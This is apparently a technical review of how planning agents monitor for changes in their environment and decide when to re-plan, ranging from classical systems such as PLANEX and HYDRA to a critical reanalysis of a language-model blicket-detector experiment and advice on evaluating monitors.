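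Re-planning with the old model works when the state has changed but the rules have not, for example when the agent's login has expired. Fritz describes Bjäreland's simple 1999 method for telling a changed state from changed rules. If something unexpected happens while the agent is not acting, an outside event probably caused it, and the agent should correct its record of the state. If it happens after an action, the agent should correct its description of that action. The method fails when an action has delayed effects, because the agent will attribute them to an outside event. It also ignores chance, so the agent would rewrite its description of the record service after every tenth call.

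### Checking only what the remaining plan needs

Many changes don't affect the current plan. In 1972, the developers of Shakey, an early mobile robot, gave it a program called PLANEX that ignored such changes. PLANEX worked backwards from the goal to find the conditions that each remaining step depended on, a method later researchers call regression.

Suppose an agent plans to log in, fetch a customer's record and email it to the customer. Before sending the email, it needs the record and the customer's email address. Before fetching the record, it needs the address and a valid login. PLANEX works backwards from the goal until it finds a step whose conditions all hold, then carries out that step. If a colleague has already supplied the record, the agent goes straight to the email. If the login has expired, it logs in again. It re-plans only if no step's conditions hold.

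PLANEX assumes that actions work as described. Fritz points out that it can therefore repeat a broken action forever.

Checking conditions takes time, and a condition that fails now may hold again when the plan needs it. For example, a traffic jam may clear before an agent several hours away reaches it. *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions* (Boutilier, 2000) decides whether to make each check by weighing the resources it uses against the chance that the result would change the plan. The calculation requires the probability that each condition will fail, the loss from acting when it has failed, and the value of the best alternative plan. Engineers may not know these figures, especially for faults they have never seen.

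A plan can also remain valid but stop being the best one. *Monitoring Plan Optimality During Execution* (Fritz and McIlraith, 2007) extends regression to this case. The method stores the alternatives that the planner rejected while searching for the best plan, along with formulas for evaluating them in terms of the current state. When something changes, the monitor recalculates only the formulas that mention it, and triggers re-planning if an alternative now looks better.

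In one of their examples, an agent has to buy goods at one of two markets. Suppose driving to the first market costs 4 and each item there costs 3, while driving to the second costs 10 and each item costs 2. For five items, the first market is cheaper, at 19 against 20. If the order grows to eight items, the second is cheaper, at 26 against 28, and the agent should re-plan. If a market appears in none of the stored formulas, a change in its prices requires no calculation.

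Fritz and McIlraith made 2,574 changes to planning problems of this kind. In 1,785 cases, the monitor confirmed that the plan was still the best. In 105 cases, the plan had become invalid. In the other 684, the monitor triggered re-planning, although the old plan was still the best in 340 of them. The method allows such false alarms, but it provably never continues with a plan that is no longer optimal under the model. On average it was about 209 times faster than re-planning after every change, and it was slower in only eight cases.

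This guarantee assumes that the agent's description of its actions stays correct, so it would not have helped the soccer robot. For the record service, an engineer could treat the success rate as part of the state, update it with a statistical detector, and use the optimality monitor to check whether the new value matters. *Monitoring Policy Execution* (Fritz and McIlraith, 2007) addresses the harder case in which actions have random outcomes and the model may be wrong.

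### Systems that revise the model before re-planning

Several systems correct the model before they compute a new plan. Ferrando and Cardoso (2025), in *Runtime Monitoring of Action Specifications for Replanning in Classical Planning*, work with planners that describe each action by its preconditions and effects. A faulty actuator or sensor can make such a description wrong. Their software generates monitors that detect failed actions from the execution trace. The monitors determine how and when to update the description, and the planner uses the updated version. For the soccer robot, such an update could remove "the ball moves" from the effects of kicking, and the new plan would have the robot push the ball instead. Ferrando and Cardoso also built a tool that generates a simulation from a planning problem, and evaluated their approach on several existing planning domains.

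#### HYDRA

*Self-monitoring Adaptive AI Agents Operating in Open Worlds*, by Piotrowski, Stern and colleagues, describes HYDRA, an agent that plans with a model of both discrete actions and continuous physical processes. It has three main monitors. One checks for unknown types of object, one measures how far events depart from the model's predictions, and one compares the agent's score with the expected score. Another component combines their results with other evidence, such as whether the agent completed its task, to decide whether to revise the model. The researchers tried several general ways of making this decision but settled on separate rules for each domain.

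HYDRA revises the model by searching through sequences of small changes, such as adding a fixed amount to a physical constant, until the model is consistent with the observations. Suppose an agent used this method for the record service and could change the success rate in steps of 10 percentage points. In 40 calls, the expected number of failures is 4 at the original rate of 90%, 8 at 80%, 12 at 70% and 16 at 60%. If 14 of the last 40 calls failed, the search would stop at 70% or 60%. Both are below 75%, so the agent would switch to the other service.

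Piotrowski and colleagues tested HYDRA on a cart that balances a pole, a version of Angry Birds and a task in Minecraft. In the cart test, they made the cart ten times heavier partway through and compared HYDRA with a planner that never revised its model and with reinforcement learners. They report that HYDRA adapted to certain types of change after few interactions. An engineer can read its repairs, such as "increase the pole's length by 0.3" or "increase gravity by 1.0".

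A repair that fits the observations may still be wrong about the cause. For example, a heavier cart and a weaker motor both make the cart accelerate more slowly, so either could explain the same data. The mistake matters only when the agent faces a task in which the two explanations predict different results. The search also can't find a change outside its list of modifications.

#### EMPIRIC

EMPIRIC, the robot agent that writes code for missing physical mechanisms, can make larger revisions. Its trigger accounts for uncertainty. The agent doesn't know the exact state of the world or the exact values in its model, so it draws a set of possible combinations from its current beliefs. After each step of the plan, it checks the expected outcome in every draw and stops the plan if the outcome holds in fewer than half. With 20 draws, for example, it would stop if two glued blocks were attached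 in only nine. A threshold of one half makes sense if stopping needlessly and carrying on wrongly are equally bad. Before a step that the agent can't undo, a designer might require a higher proportion.

To decide what to revise, the agent replays its recorded actions in its simulator. If some value of a quantity, such as the glue's curing time, reproduces the observations, the agent only has to re-estimate that quantity. If no value does, it adds or changes a mechanism.

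Liang and colleagues report that EMPIRIC solved all 25 runs, while three competing agents each solved 14 to 16. EMPIRIC solved 20 runs without its fitted estimates of the model's quantities and 21 without explicit uncertainty. The gap between the complete system and these reduced versions was largest in a task where the agent releases balloons that it can't retrieve. The complete system solved all five runs of that task, and the reduced versions solved two and three. A typical run took 107 minutes, compared with 64 for an agent without a supplied simulator.

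The mechanisms in these tests were missing from the start, and none changed during a run. EMPIRIC estimates quantities from all its recorded experience, so after a regime change it would probably have the same problem as the slow Bayesian learner described earlier. The agent would need to discard or discount records from before the change.

#### Active Epistemic Control

An agent may also plan on assumptions it has never checked. *Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning* (Qu, 2026) separates facts the agent has checked from facts a model has predicted. In a household task, the agent might need to know whether a microwave is open. If the prediction is uncertain or close to 50%, the agent looks. Otherwise, it uses the prediction to narrow its candidate plans. It commits to a plan only if checked facts, or facts that follow from them, satisfy all the plan's preconditions.

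After that, the system re-plans when an action fails unexpectedly or an observation contradicts a checked fact that the remaining plan needs. The new observation replaces the old fact. If a rule for inferring facts repeatedly gives wrong answers, the system can disable it or restrict when it applies.

Qu proves that when the agent commits to a plan, the plan is feasible with probability at least 1 minus the sum of the error probabilities of the facts the agent has looked up. If the agent looks up five facts and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the plan is feasible with probability at least 95%. The proof assumes that the system's verification step is sound and that the facts given at the start are correct.

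On 134 household tasks, the method succeeded 98.7% of the time, compared with 98.3% for the best competitor, a difference of less than one task. Removing the verification step had a clearer effect, making failures more than four times as common and doubling the number of re-planning rounds from three to six. These tasks test how an agent handles missing information in a world that otherwise stays the same. When the world can change, a checked fact can become outdated, so the agent also needs a rule for when to check it again.

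### How often to reconsider

*Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) compares bold agents, which finish their current plan before considering another, with cautious agents, which reconsider before every action. Kinny and Georgeff tested them in Tileworld, a simulated grid on which an agent scores points by reaching holes that appear and disappear. An agent's performance depended on how often it reconsidered and how quickly the world changed.

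Ten years later, Schut and Wooldridge's *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* let the agent decide when to reconsider. The agent treats thinking as an action and chooses it only if its estimated value is higher than that of the next move. In Tileworld, the agent divides the average distance to a square by the number of holes that have probably appeared since it last reconsidered. If the result is smaller than the distance to its current target, it reconsiders. For example, if the average distance is 10 steps and two new holes have probably appeared, the result is 5, so the agent reconsiders a target 12 steps away but continues towards one 3 steps away.

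Schut and Wooldridge varied the world's rate of change on a scale from 1 to 80. When planning took no time, the bold agent did better than the cautious one up to a rate of about 28 and worse above that. The adaptive agent beat both at every rate. When each plan took four time steps, the cautious agent's performance fell the most because it planned before every move. The bold and adaptive agents then scored about the same, but the adaptive agent made far fewer moves.

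The adaptive agent knew how often holes appeared and that this rate would not change. Most agents lack such information, but they can use a detector instead and reconsider their plan when an alarm suggests that it has lost value.

### When a new plan is worth the cost

Suppose that p is the probability that the world has changed, d is the loss per step from keeping the old plan if it has, N is the number of steps left, and C is the cost of re-planning. If the new plan removes the whole loss, re-planning pays when

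p · d · N > C.

If there is a 50% chance of a change, keeping the old plan after a change loses 0.3 per step, and re-planning itself incurs a loss of 10, then re-planning is worthwhile when more than 10 / (0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 67 steps remain. In the running example, the loss from keeping the old plan is 0.3 failed calls per step if another service still succeeds 90% of the time. If the only alternative succeeds 75% of the time, that loss is 0.15 and re-planning is worthwhile only when more than about 133 steps remain.

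An alarm can realistically have a 50% chance of being genuine. With the CUSUM threshold of 6.9, a false alarm occurs about once every 8,900 calls. If the success rate falls once every 10,000 calls, slightly fewer than half of all alarms are genuine.

The formula compares re-planning now with never re-planning, but the agent can also gather more evidence first. Suppose it makes five more calls as part of its normal work and re-plans only if at least two fail. It would then re-plan 66% of the time if the success rate has fallen to 60%, and 8% of the time if it is still 90%. The table shows the expected net gain, in failed calls avoided, compared with keeping the old plan.

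| Steps left | Re-plan now | Make five more calls first |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | −2.5 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| 200 | 20.0 | 15.7 |

With 50 steps left, re-planning immediately is a mistake, but checking first is worthwhile. With 200 steps left, waiting costs more than it saves.

A new plan may also remove only part of the loss. When they received every relevant update, the language-model agents in the city-planning tests regained 62% of what they had lost. At that rate, the break-even point rises from 67 steps to about 108. An agent that re-plans with an unrevised model and gets the same plan regains nothing, so it never reaches the break-even point.

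### Re-planning without progress

An agent can re-plan repeatedly without getting closer to its goal. One cause is a monitor that still tests against the old regime. If the agent has revised its estimate to 60% but the CUSUM still compares outcomes with 90%, it will raise an alarm about every 21 calls. The monitor needs the new estimate too. *A Temporal Logic-Based Planning and Execution Monitoring System* (Kvarnström, Heintz and Doherty, 2008) describes a system that uses the same domain description for planning and monitoring, so a correction to it can reach both.

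Noise can also make an agent switch back and forth between plans. Suppose the record service now succeeds 75% of the time, the same as the alternative, and the agent estimates its rate from the last 100 calls. The estimate has a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, so it will keep crossing 75%, and each crossing could trigger a pointless change of plan.

Separate thresholds for the alarm and the all-clear prevent this. The agent could leave the record service when its estimated rate drops below 65% and return only when it rises above 85%. Both thresholds are more than two standard deviations from 75%, so chance crossings are uncommon. However, the agent may stay with a service that is up to 10 points worse than the alternative, causing up to one extra failure in every ten calls.

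A waiting period after each new plan gives the agent time to collect data. At a true success rate of 60%, an estimate from 13 calls has a standard error of 14 points, and one from 50 calls has a standard error of 7. Another real change may occur during the wait, so the agent should still respond to alarms about serious harm.

If regimes recur, the agent can keep a library of past ones. Suppose the library contains the 90% and 60% regimes, and the operator has just repaired the service. If the agent starts with even odds, it needs about 13 calls on average to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of 90%. Estimating an unknown rate near 90% with a standard error of 5 points would take 36 calls. The agent can also store the plan that worked in each regime and adapt it, as some of the planners in Fritz's survey do. It still has to check whether any stored regime fits the data.

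In a fast-changing world, a plan can be outdated before the planner finishes it. *Generating Optimal Plans in Highly-Dynamic Domains* (Fritz and McIlraith, 2009) handles this by ignoring changes that don't affect the search and updating the existing search for those that do, instead of starting again.

Limiting repeated attempts helps guard against all these problems. For example, if two new plans fail at the same step, the agent could stop re-planning and revise its model. If the revised model fails too, a fallback can take over.

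### Handing control to a fallback

A common arrangement, called Simplex, pairs a capable controller that nobody has fully verified with a simpler one that engineers have proved safe. A monitor switches to the simpler controller when it detects that the capable one may be unsafe. The simpler controller usually performs worse. It might slow a car and pull it over, or have an agent that looks up records save its results and ask a person for help.

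*Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy* (Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends this arrangement to several capable controllers. Its example is a car with several lane-keeping neural networks, each of which may work best in different conditions. The monitor learns to estimate the probability that each network will break a safety rule, given conditions such as the weather and time of day. It chooses the network with the lowest estimate, or the fallback if every estimate is too high. In two simulated driving scenarios, this improved both safety and performance compared with methods that ignored the conditions.

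The researchers note that a monitor can be too conservative and switch to the fallback unnecessarily. It can also become outdated. If the brakes wear down and the monitor has no measurement of their condition, it will keep using probabilities learned when the brakes were new. A separate monitor of the car's model could detect that.

Stringer and colleagues recommend a controlled stop when learning from failure would itself be unsafe, as it might be for a drone. This or any other fallback must not depend on whatever has changed. On the slippery road described earlier, emergency braking fails for the same reason as normal braking, and a backup service that reads from the record service's faulty database will return the same errors.

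## A language-model agent whose monitors expand its hypotheses

After an alarm, an agent can revise its model only if it can find a better hypothesis. In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026) gave a language-model agent monitors that track its experiments and add a new hypothesis for it to investigate when its current ones no longer seem to fit. The researchers conclude that this prevents premature commitment to outdated hypotheses. The monitors helped in the hardest test, but much of the benefit may have come from making the agent experiment for longer, whether or not anything had changed.

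### A machine whose rule changes

The task comes from developmental psychology, where researchers use a "blicket detector" to study how children work out causes. In an interview with CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, the psychologist Alison Gopnik describes the detector as a little box that lights up and plays music when someone puts certain objects on it. Those objects are called blickets.

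The main version for agents has five objects, A to E. At each step, the agent places an object on the detector, removes one, or submits its final answer. It has 75 steps and learns only whether the detector is active. The detector activates when all the blickets are on it together if the rule is conjunctive, or when any one of them is on it if the rule is disjunctive. A correct answer names the exact set of blickets and the type of rule.

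The instructions describe both types of rule but do not mention that the rule can change, as it does in the hidden-moderator condition. The detector might first respond to A and B together. After N activations, usually three, a new rule replaces the old one without notice. In the easy version, C alone now activates the detector, while the hard version requires C, D and E together, one of ten possible sets of three. The correct answer is then the new rule, so an agent that submits "A and B" straight after the third activation is wrong, even though all its observations support that answer.

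### The graph and the monitors

Alderete and colleagues compared three agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.5. The base agent had only the task description.

The second agent also had a context graph, which divides the work into stages. Each stage has an objective, guidelines and a list of stages that may follow. The four stages were testing single objects, testing combinations, evaluating hypotheses and verifying the answer. The agent chose when to move on, and software rejected any move that the graph did not permit. The graph guides the agent's reasoning but does not prove anything about it. All four researchers are affiliated with Amigo AI, which builds agents with such graphs. *Context Graphs*, part of the company's documentation, warns developers not to treat graph text as a formal guarantee.

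The third agent had the graph and four monitors, called dynamic behaviours. Each monitor checked for evidence of one possibility that the graph omits: that the standard rules are insufficient, that the order of placement matters, that the detector works only some of the time, or that the rule has changed.

The rule-change monitor works as follows:

1. Ordinary code checks that at least 10 steps have passed and that this monitor has not yet fired in the current trial.
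2. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, receives the last five messages, each cut to 300 characters, along with the agent's current stage and a summary of its exploration. It scores from 0 to 10 how clearly a rule that used to work has stopped working.
3. The monitor can fire if the score is 6 or more. If several monitors reach 6, the one with the highest score fires, and at most one other may fire if its score is within a point of the highest.
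4. The software adds a "moderator detection" stage to the graph. Its guidelines tell the agent to count earlier activations, test the objects again singly and in combination, and consider whether the rule has switched permanently or goes back and forth.
5. A system message informs the agent that the rule appears to have changed and that the new stage is available. The agent decides whether to go there.

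The separate monitor and the running record come from runtime verification, but there is no formal specification. Haiku's score is a judgement, and because the researchers ran the model with random sampling, the same record could receive a 5 one time and a 7 another. The messages also appear to include the agent's own reasoning, so if the agent has just written that the rule seems different, Haiku may only be repeating the agent's conclusion.

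An exact monitor would be easy to write for this task. Five objects allow 57 rules of the two permitted types. As with the car's candidate models, a program could delete each rule that an observation contradicts and raise an alarm when none remains. If A and B activate the detector and later fail to, no rule remains. This monitor would never raise a false alarm if the detector followed a fixed, deterministic rule. But it could not tell a changed rule from an unreliable detector, whereas a language model can at least choose among explanations that someone has written in plain words.

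### Accuracy and the 94% figure

The main series had 1,085 trials, including pilots and variations. All three agents always solved the standard tasks, in which the rule stays the same. For the hidden-moderator condition, the researchers sorted the trials by the number of activations:

- With fewer than N, the rule never changed, and the agent's answer was correct.
- With exactly N, the rule changed on the last activation, and the agent submitted the old rule, which was wrong.
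- With more than N, the agent had activated the detector under the new rule. These trials are "reasoning-eligible".

Reasoning-eligible accuracy is the fraction of eligible trials that end in a correct answer. The table gives the results for a change after three activations, with 110 trials per agent for the easy new rule and 50 for the hard one.

| | Base agent | With graph | With graph and monitors |
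|---|---|---|---|
| Easy rule: all trials correct | 87.3% | 77.3% | 89.1% |
| Easy rule: exactly three activations | 10.9% | 21.8% | 9.1% |
| Easy rule: reasoning-eligible accuracy | 97.5% | 98.7% | 97.9% |
| Hard rule: all trials correct | 70.0% | 68.0% | 90.0% |
| Hard rule: exactly three activations | 14.0% | 28.0% | 6.0% |
| Hard rule: reasoning-eligible accuracy | 73.3% | 93.9% | 95.3% |

On the hard rule, reasoning-eligible accuracy rose by 22.0 percentage points from the base agent to the full system. Adding the graph accounts for 20.6 of those points, or 94%. In all eight of its mistakes in eligible trials, the base agent answered that all five objects were blickets. It had apparently detected that the old rule no longer worked but had not narrowed down the new one. The graph's instructions to test combinations systematically helped the agent do so.

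Across all the hard trials, the graph alone lowered the number of correct answers from 35 to 34 out of 50, and adding the monitors raised it to 45. The whole improvement in overall accuracy, which the 94% does not measure, came with the monitors. According to Alderete and colleagues, the graph helps the agent reason better about the new rule but also leads more agents to trigger the change and then submit the old answer, and the monitors keep them from submitting too early.

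That account fits the figures, but the 94% is imprecise. The 20.6-point gain comes from 30 trials with the base agent and 33 with the graph, so its 95% margin of error is about ±18 points. No agent had monitors without a graph, and the monitors might have accounted for a larger share if they had been added first.

The full system's lead over the base agent is also uneven. With the easy rule, it was ahead by only two trials in 110. It led by 93.3% to 76.7% in the first batch but was slightly behind in the next two, one of which was a pre-registered replication. With the hard rule and a limit of 50 steps instead of 75, it solved 18 of 25 trials and the base agent solved 17.

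### Which trials count as eligible

The researchers introduced the eligibility measure after noticing the exactly-N failures in an early run, then applied it to every run, including the later one with the hard rule. The measure's purpose is sound, because an agent can't reason about a change it has seen no evidence of.

But the measure counts only activations, so it ignores evidence from failed attempts. An agent that tries A and B again after the change and sees them fail has strong evidence of the change, yet its activation count stays at N. Under the hard rule, a trial becomes eligible only after the agent places C, D and E on the detector together, perhaps with other objects. By then the agent has already found a combination that works, so the measure may leave out agents that noticed the change but got no further.

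The published counts suggest that this happened at least twice. In a test where the rule changed after five activations, the rule-change monitor fired in 21 trials, but only 19 of those were eligible. The other two had exactly five activations, so the agent supposedly saw nothing after the change. According to the paper, the monitor correctly detected the change in both.

Comparing accuracy on eligible trials can also mislead because the agents choose how long to experiment. The hard rule produced 30 eligible trials for the base agent and 43 for the full system, and the two sets may differ in difficulty. Accuracy over all trials avoids this problem, so it is useful alongside accuracy on eligible trials.

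### Detecting a change or exploring for longer

With the hard rule, the monitors reduced exactly-N failures from 14 to 3, which is the main evidence that they prevent premature commitment. But in a typical exactly-N trial, the agent submits its answer before testing anything under the new rule, so there is no evidence of the change for a rule-change monitor to detect. The monitor can fire for a good reason only after the old combination fails a test, and running that extra test would itself have prevented the failure.

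Something else must therefore have kept many of the agents from stopping. In the test where the rule changed after five activations, the full system reached the change in 27 of 50 trials, compared with 9 for the agent with only a graph and 3 for the base agent. The full system's extra activations came before the rule changed, so detecting the change can't explain them. The monitors must have led the agent to experiment for longer even while the original rule held.

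One possible cause is the monitor for stalled exploration, which can fire after six steps if the detector has never been active. An agent that starts by testing objects one at a time will often meet this condition, because the first rule needs two objects together. The monitor then sends the agent a message that its observations don't fit the standard rules, which is false at that point. The new stage includes advice to consider order, chance and rule changes, which might well lead the agent to run more tests before answering. The paper does not report how often this monitor fired in the hidden-moderator trials.

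Longer exploration helped when the change came after three activations and hurt when it came after five. In the five-activation test, the base agent was right in all 50 trials, usually because it answered before the rule could change. The full system was right in 42, and the other eight were exactly-N failures. The worse result is partly an artefact of the benchmark, where the agent's own successes trigger the change, whereas a record service can deteriorate regardless of how often the agent tests it.

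The agents failed because they stopped testing too soon. Unlike the agents described earlier, which carried on despite contrary evidence, they dropped the old rule once they found evidence against it. In the hard-rule run, no agent submitted "A and B" in an eligible trial, with or without monitors. An instruction to repeat the successful test twice before answering might have had much the same effect as the monitors.

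The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of detecting a change from the effect of being told about it. When the rule-change monitor fires, the agent receives the correct hypothesis and a procedure for investigating it. The experiment did not test a message without the new stage, a message triggered by the change itself, or a message sent when nothing had changed, so it can't show how much the monitor's detection adds to the advice it delivers.

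### Firing rates and false alarms

Alderete and colleagues report a sensitivity of 100% for the rule-change monitor, but they calculate it only over the 132 trials in which the agent went on to find the new rule. The monitor fired in 136 (87%) of the 157 trials in which the rule changed.

Most of the misses were unavoidable. In the runs with five objects, the published counts imply that the monitor fired in 114 of the 115 eligible trials, which is a good detection rate for changes the agent has had a chance to observe. The paper gives no average delay between the change and the alarm, and its table of firings omits the hard-rule run, where the monitors appeared most useful.

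The researchers also describe the monitor's firing as necessary for adapting to the new rule, but this holds only in the monitored agent's trials. The base agent, which had no monitor, still found the easy new rule in 79 of 81 eligible trials. Seeing the old combination fail can both prompt the agent to look for a new rule and cause the monitor to fire, so the firing may not be the cause of success.

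The reported "positive predictive value" of 97.1% is the fraction of firings that preceded a correct final answer, so it is not a false alarm rate either. In the four exceptions, the monitor detected the change but the agent then failed. An early pilot suggested that a threshold of 7 would produce fewer false firings, but the researchers kept 6 for all four monitors to avoid tuning each one to its condition. They give no rate of rule-change alarms for the standard tasks, where nothing changes, or for the unreliable detector, where a good combination often seems to stop working.

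The log of firings is still useful because it records when the monitor fired, its score and the stage it added, so an engineer can find when the agent's task was redefined. In the base agent, a comparable change may be spread over many messages.

### Hypotheses written in advance

Alderete and colleagues acknowledge that they knew the rule would change and wrote a monitor for that possibility. Their system selects among prepared hypotheses and, unlike the children who inspired the task, does not invent new ones. They propose a harder test in which an agent meets several hidden rule changes with different objects and has to learn for itself that rules can change.

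The researchers give three reasons for not including all four extra stages in the graph from the start: a small graph is simpler, children seem to consider new kinds of rule only when the evidence demands it, and separate monitors make it possible to measure what each part contributes. However, they did not compare this design with a larger fixed graph. Amigo AI supports both approaches. According to Amigo AI's *Dynamic Behaviors*, its Classic interface can add an instruction or change the available tools for one turn. Its Platform interface doesn't run such behaviours, so developers write conditional behaviour into the graph instead.

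It is also debatable whether the monitors expand the agent's hypotheses or only its instructions. The original graph has no stage for a changed rule, but the language model already has the concept of one. The base agent succeeded with the easy rule, which shows that it could work with a change it had observed. A monitor that adds a stage makes one idea more prominent, which can be useful, but this is a smaller step than writing a missing physical mechanism, as EMPIRIC does.

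### Chance and order

The monitors did not improve the success rate in the stochastic condition, where the correct pair of objects activates the detector only 70% of the time. The base agent and the agent with a graph each solved 76.7% of 30 trials, and the full system solved 73.3%. The monitor for unreliability fired in 77% of trials, so the system often detected the problem without solving it. The new stage instructed the agent to repeat tests and estimate the probability, but gave it no rule for weighing the results. One simple rule would be to reject a pair only after three failures in a row, which the correct pair would produce only 2.7% of the time.

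This condition is the closest to the record service. The service still works most of the time after its success rate falls, so Haiku might reasonably conclude that nothing has "stopped working". Five messages probably cover only two or three calls, while the CUSUM described earlier needs about 15 calls after the change to detect it. A statistical detector should therefore trigger the alarm, and the language model could then suggest explanations, such as a fault that affects only some customers.

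In the order-sensitive condition, the detector responds to A followed by B but not to B followed by A. With four objects and 100 steps, the base agent solved 6 of 30 trials and the full system solved 9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 125 steps, the base agent did better than the full system because the monitors made the agent settle on an answer too early, which they are meant to prevent.

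The researchers revised the benchmark and the agents over many runs, so they may have fitted the system to the hidden-moderator task. They reply that the main effects were large and recurred across batches, and that similar efforts, including four major redesigns of the graph, produced no reliable gain in the other two conditions. This pattern makes general overfitting less likely, but it would also appear if the monitors mainly encourage more testing, which helps most when the agent's main mistake is stopping early. All the experiments used models from one company, and newer models are now available.

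### Hypotheses proposed during the task

A language model can also propose hypotheses while the agent works. *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents HUME, a system that does this for household robots. A robot asked to fetch a zero-sugar drink might start by guessing that there is one in the refrigerator. For each guess, the language model adds a condition the robot must meet before checking it, such as holding the can to check its label.

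The planner includes these checks in the plan and assumes they will succeed. It gives actions that rely on an unchecked guess ten times the usual penalty, which favors plans that check first. If the can contains sugar, HUME marks the guess as false, the language model suggests another, and the planner makes a new plan. In another demonstration, a robot guessed that each press of a microwave button would add 10 seconds. The display showed 5, so the robot corrected its model and set the required 40 seconds.

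In simulated and real homes, planners that treated such guesses as uncertain did better than planners that treated them as facts. The method assumes that the instructions name the missing concepts and that the language model will find a correct hypothesis in a limited number of attempts. Checks can also fail, as when a robot mistook a fish burger for a chicken burger. HUME fills gaps in what the robot knows about a stable home. In the tests, no rule changed after the robot had confirmed it, so a monitor would still have to detect such changes.

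In *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds*, Gao, Guo and colleagues (2026) derive hypotheses from records of earlier runs. Their agents work with business software in which actions can have hidden side effects. For example, assigning equipment to an employee may change the equipment's priority, so that company policy then forbids a transfer. A component called WorldAbduct looks for changes that the tools' responses don't explain, proposes a hidden rule, and tests it in a fresh copy of the environment. It keeps the rule only if the evidence supports it. In tests with four language models, the share of tasks the agents completed safely was 5 to 15 percentage points higher than with the strongest competing method. Designers don't have to write every hypothesis, but the method requires a copy of the environment in which experiments do no harm.

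### Epi-Logic

*Epi-Logic* (Wetzk, 2026) takes the opposite approach and restricts the agent to frameworks that people have already approved. Wetzk proposes that designers write down the agent's way of interpreting its task as a "schema", which lists the quantities the agent observes, what it expects of them, the conditions under which those expectations apply, limits the agent must never cross, and details such as the version and approved alternatives.

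A schema for the record service might set the expected success rate for calls at 90% and apply only while the actual rate stays above 75%. A separate monitor would check that condition using information that the agent neither produces nor controls. It would also combine seven less definite signs of trouble into a score and add up increases in that score with a rule similar to CUSUM. Evidence that the agent is relying on superseded information would trigger a warning whatever the score.

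Depending on the evidence, the agent might continue with a warning, need human approval for important actions, or stop acting independently. If the schema no longer applied, the monitor would test approved alternatives in a sandbox, a separate environment where mistakes do no harm. If none passed, a person would take over. This would keep an unsuitable new hypothesis from taking effect, but would not help the agent understand a change nobody foresaw.

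Wetzk has not tested the proposal and presents its claims as hypotheses. The checks can cover only the conditions that designers have written down, and the score needs reliable data on normal operation. One planned test would compare the monitor with the same detector without outside information, and with an agent that criticises its own work using the same amount of computing power. This would show whether the monitor's independent evidence improves detection, which the blicket experiments do not establish.

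## Testing a monitor before relying on it

The blicket experiments could not separate the benefit of detecting a change from the benefit of experimenting for longer. A tester can do so by deciding in advance when and how the world will change and comparing runs that differ in only one way.

### Three kinds of run

| Runs | What the tester varies | What the runs measure |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Length of the run | False alarms |
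| Relevant change | Size, timing and kind of change | Missed changes, delay and recovery |
| Irrelevant change | Things the plan does not depend on | Alarms set off by novelty alone |

For the record service, relevant changes include drops in the success rate to 70% and 60%, a gradual decline, a fault that always affects the same customers, and a repair after the agent has moved to another service. They should come at random times, after 20 calls in some runs and 2,000 in others, so that an alarm at a fixed time can't score well. Irrelevant changes include reworded success messages, slower replies and the failure of a tool the plan doesn't use. If the plan needs only a 75% success rate, a drop to 80% is also irrelevant.

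A test with only abrupt changes will probably overstate a monitor's performance. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) tested ten detectors on 16 data streams and found that they generally did worse on gradual changes.

Each run with a change needs a matching run with the same task, agent and history but no change, like the no-shift control in Ye's tool-switching test. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows that without matching, a predictor can score well from task difficulty alone. The paper measures predictors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. In its example, an agent tries two coding tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that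 gives every run its task's failure rate scores 0.90 across the 20 runs without reading any of them, but 0.50 within either task, the same as chance. Real monitors that read the early part of a run scored only 0.50 to 0.55 within a task. Stopping runs early became worthwhile only at about 0.84 to 0.93.

A high base rate of failures can also make a monitor's score misleading. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) reports an F1 score of 0.904 for a monitor of coding agents. F1 combines the share of alarms that were right (85.9%) with the share of failures caught (95.5%). But about 84% of the runs failed, so raising an alarm on every run would have scored about 0.91.

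### Scoring the alarms

The tester needs rules for matching alarms to changes. Iovine and colleagues set a detection window that starts at the change. The first alarm in the window counts as a detection, later ones in the window count as repeats, and any alarm outside it is false. If the only alarm comes 60 calls after the change, it counts as a detection with a 100-call window. With a 50-call window, it is a false alarm and the change is a miss. *NovPhy* (2023), a test of physical reasoning, uses a stricter rule and counts a trial as correctly detected only if the agent reports nothing before the change.

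Five measures cover most of what a designer needs to know:

- false alarms per change-free step
- the share of relevant changes the monitor misses
- the detection delay
- task success after an alarm, compared with the matched run without a monitor
- the time, tool calls and failed steps that re-planning uses up

A monitor can do well on any one of the detection measures and still be useless. Haug and colleagues (2022) point out in *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams* that a detector that never raises an alarm has no false alarms. Cerqueira and colleagues average the delay only over detected changes, so a monitor that detects one change in ten immediately and misses the rest has an average delay of zero.

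Task performance can't replace these measures. Komorniczak (2026), in *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?*, rebuilt classifiers whenever a dummy detector raised a random alarm. Higher accuracy went with fewer missed changes, but also with more false alarms. Komorniczak also cites an earlier study in which rebuilding on a fixed schedule beat every detector tested. A fair test should therefore include an agent that re-plans at regular intervals without a monitor.

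The tester should also test the monitor on the agent it will be used with. Iovine and colleagues compared three detectors on one data stream, using a score that combined delay, misses and false alarms. One of them, DDM, ranked first with one type of classifier and last with another.

### No monitor, the real monitor and a perfect alarm

The tester repeats every run with no monitor, with the real monitor, and with a perfect alarm that goes off only at the moment of each relevant change. The difference in results between the real monitor and no monitor is the net effect of installing it. The improvement from no monitor to the perfect alarm shows how much this agent can gain from alarms. If that improvement is small, a better detector won't help much, and the designer should work on how the agent responds to alarms. The difference between the perfect alarm and the real monitor is the loss from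 false alarms, misses and delay.

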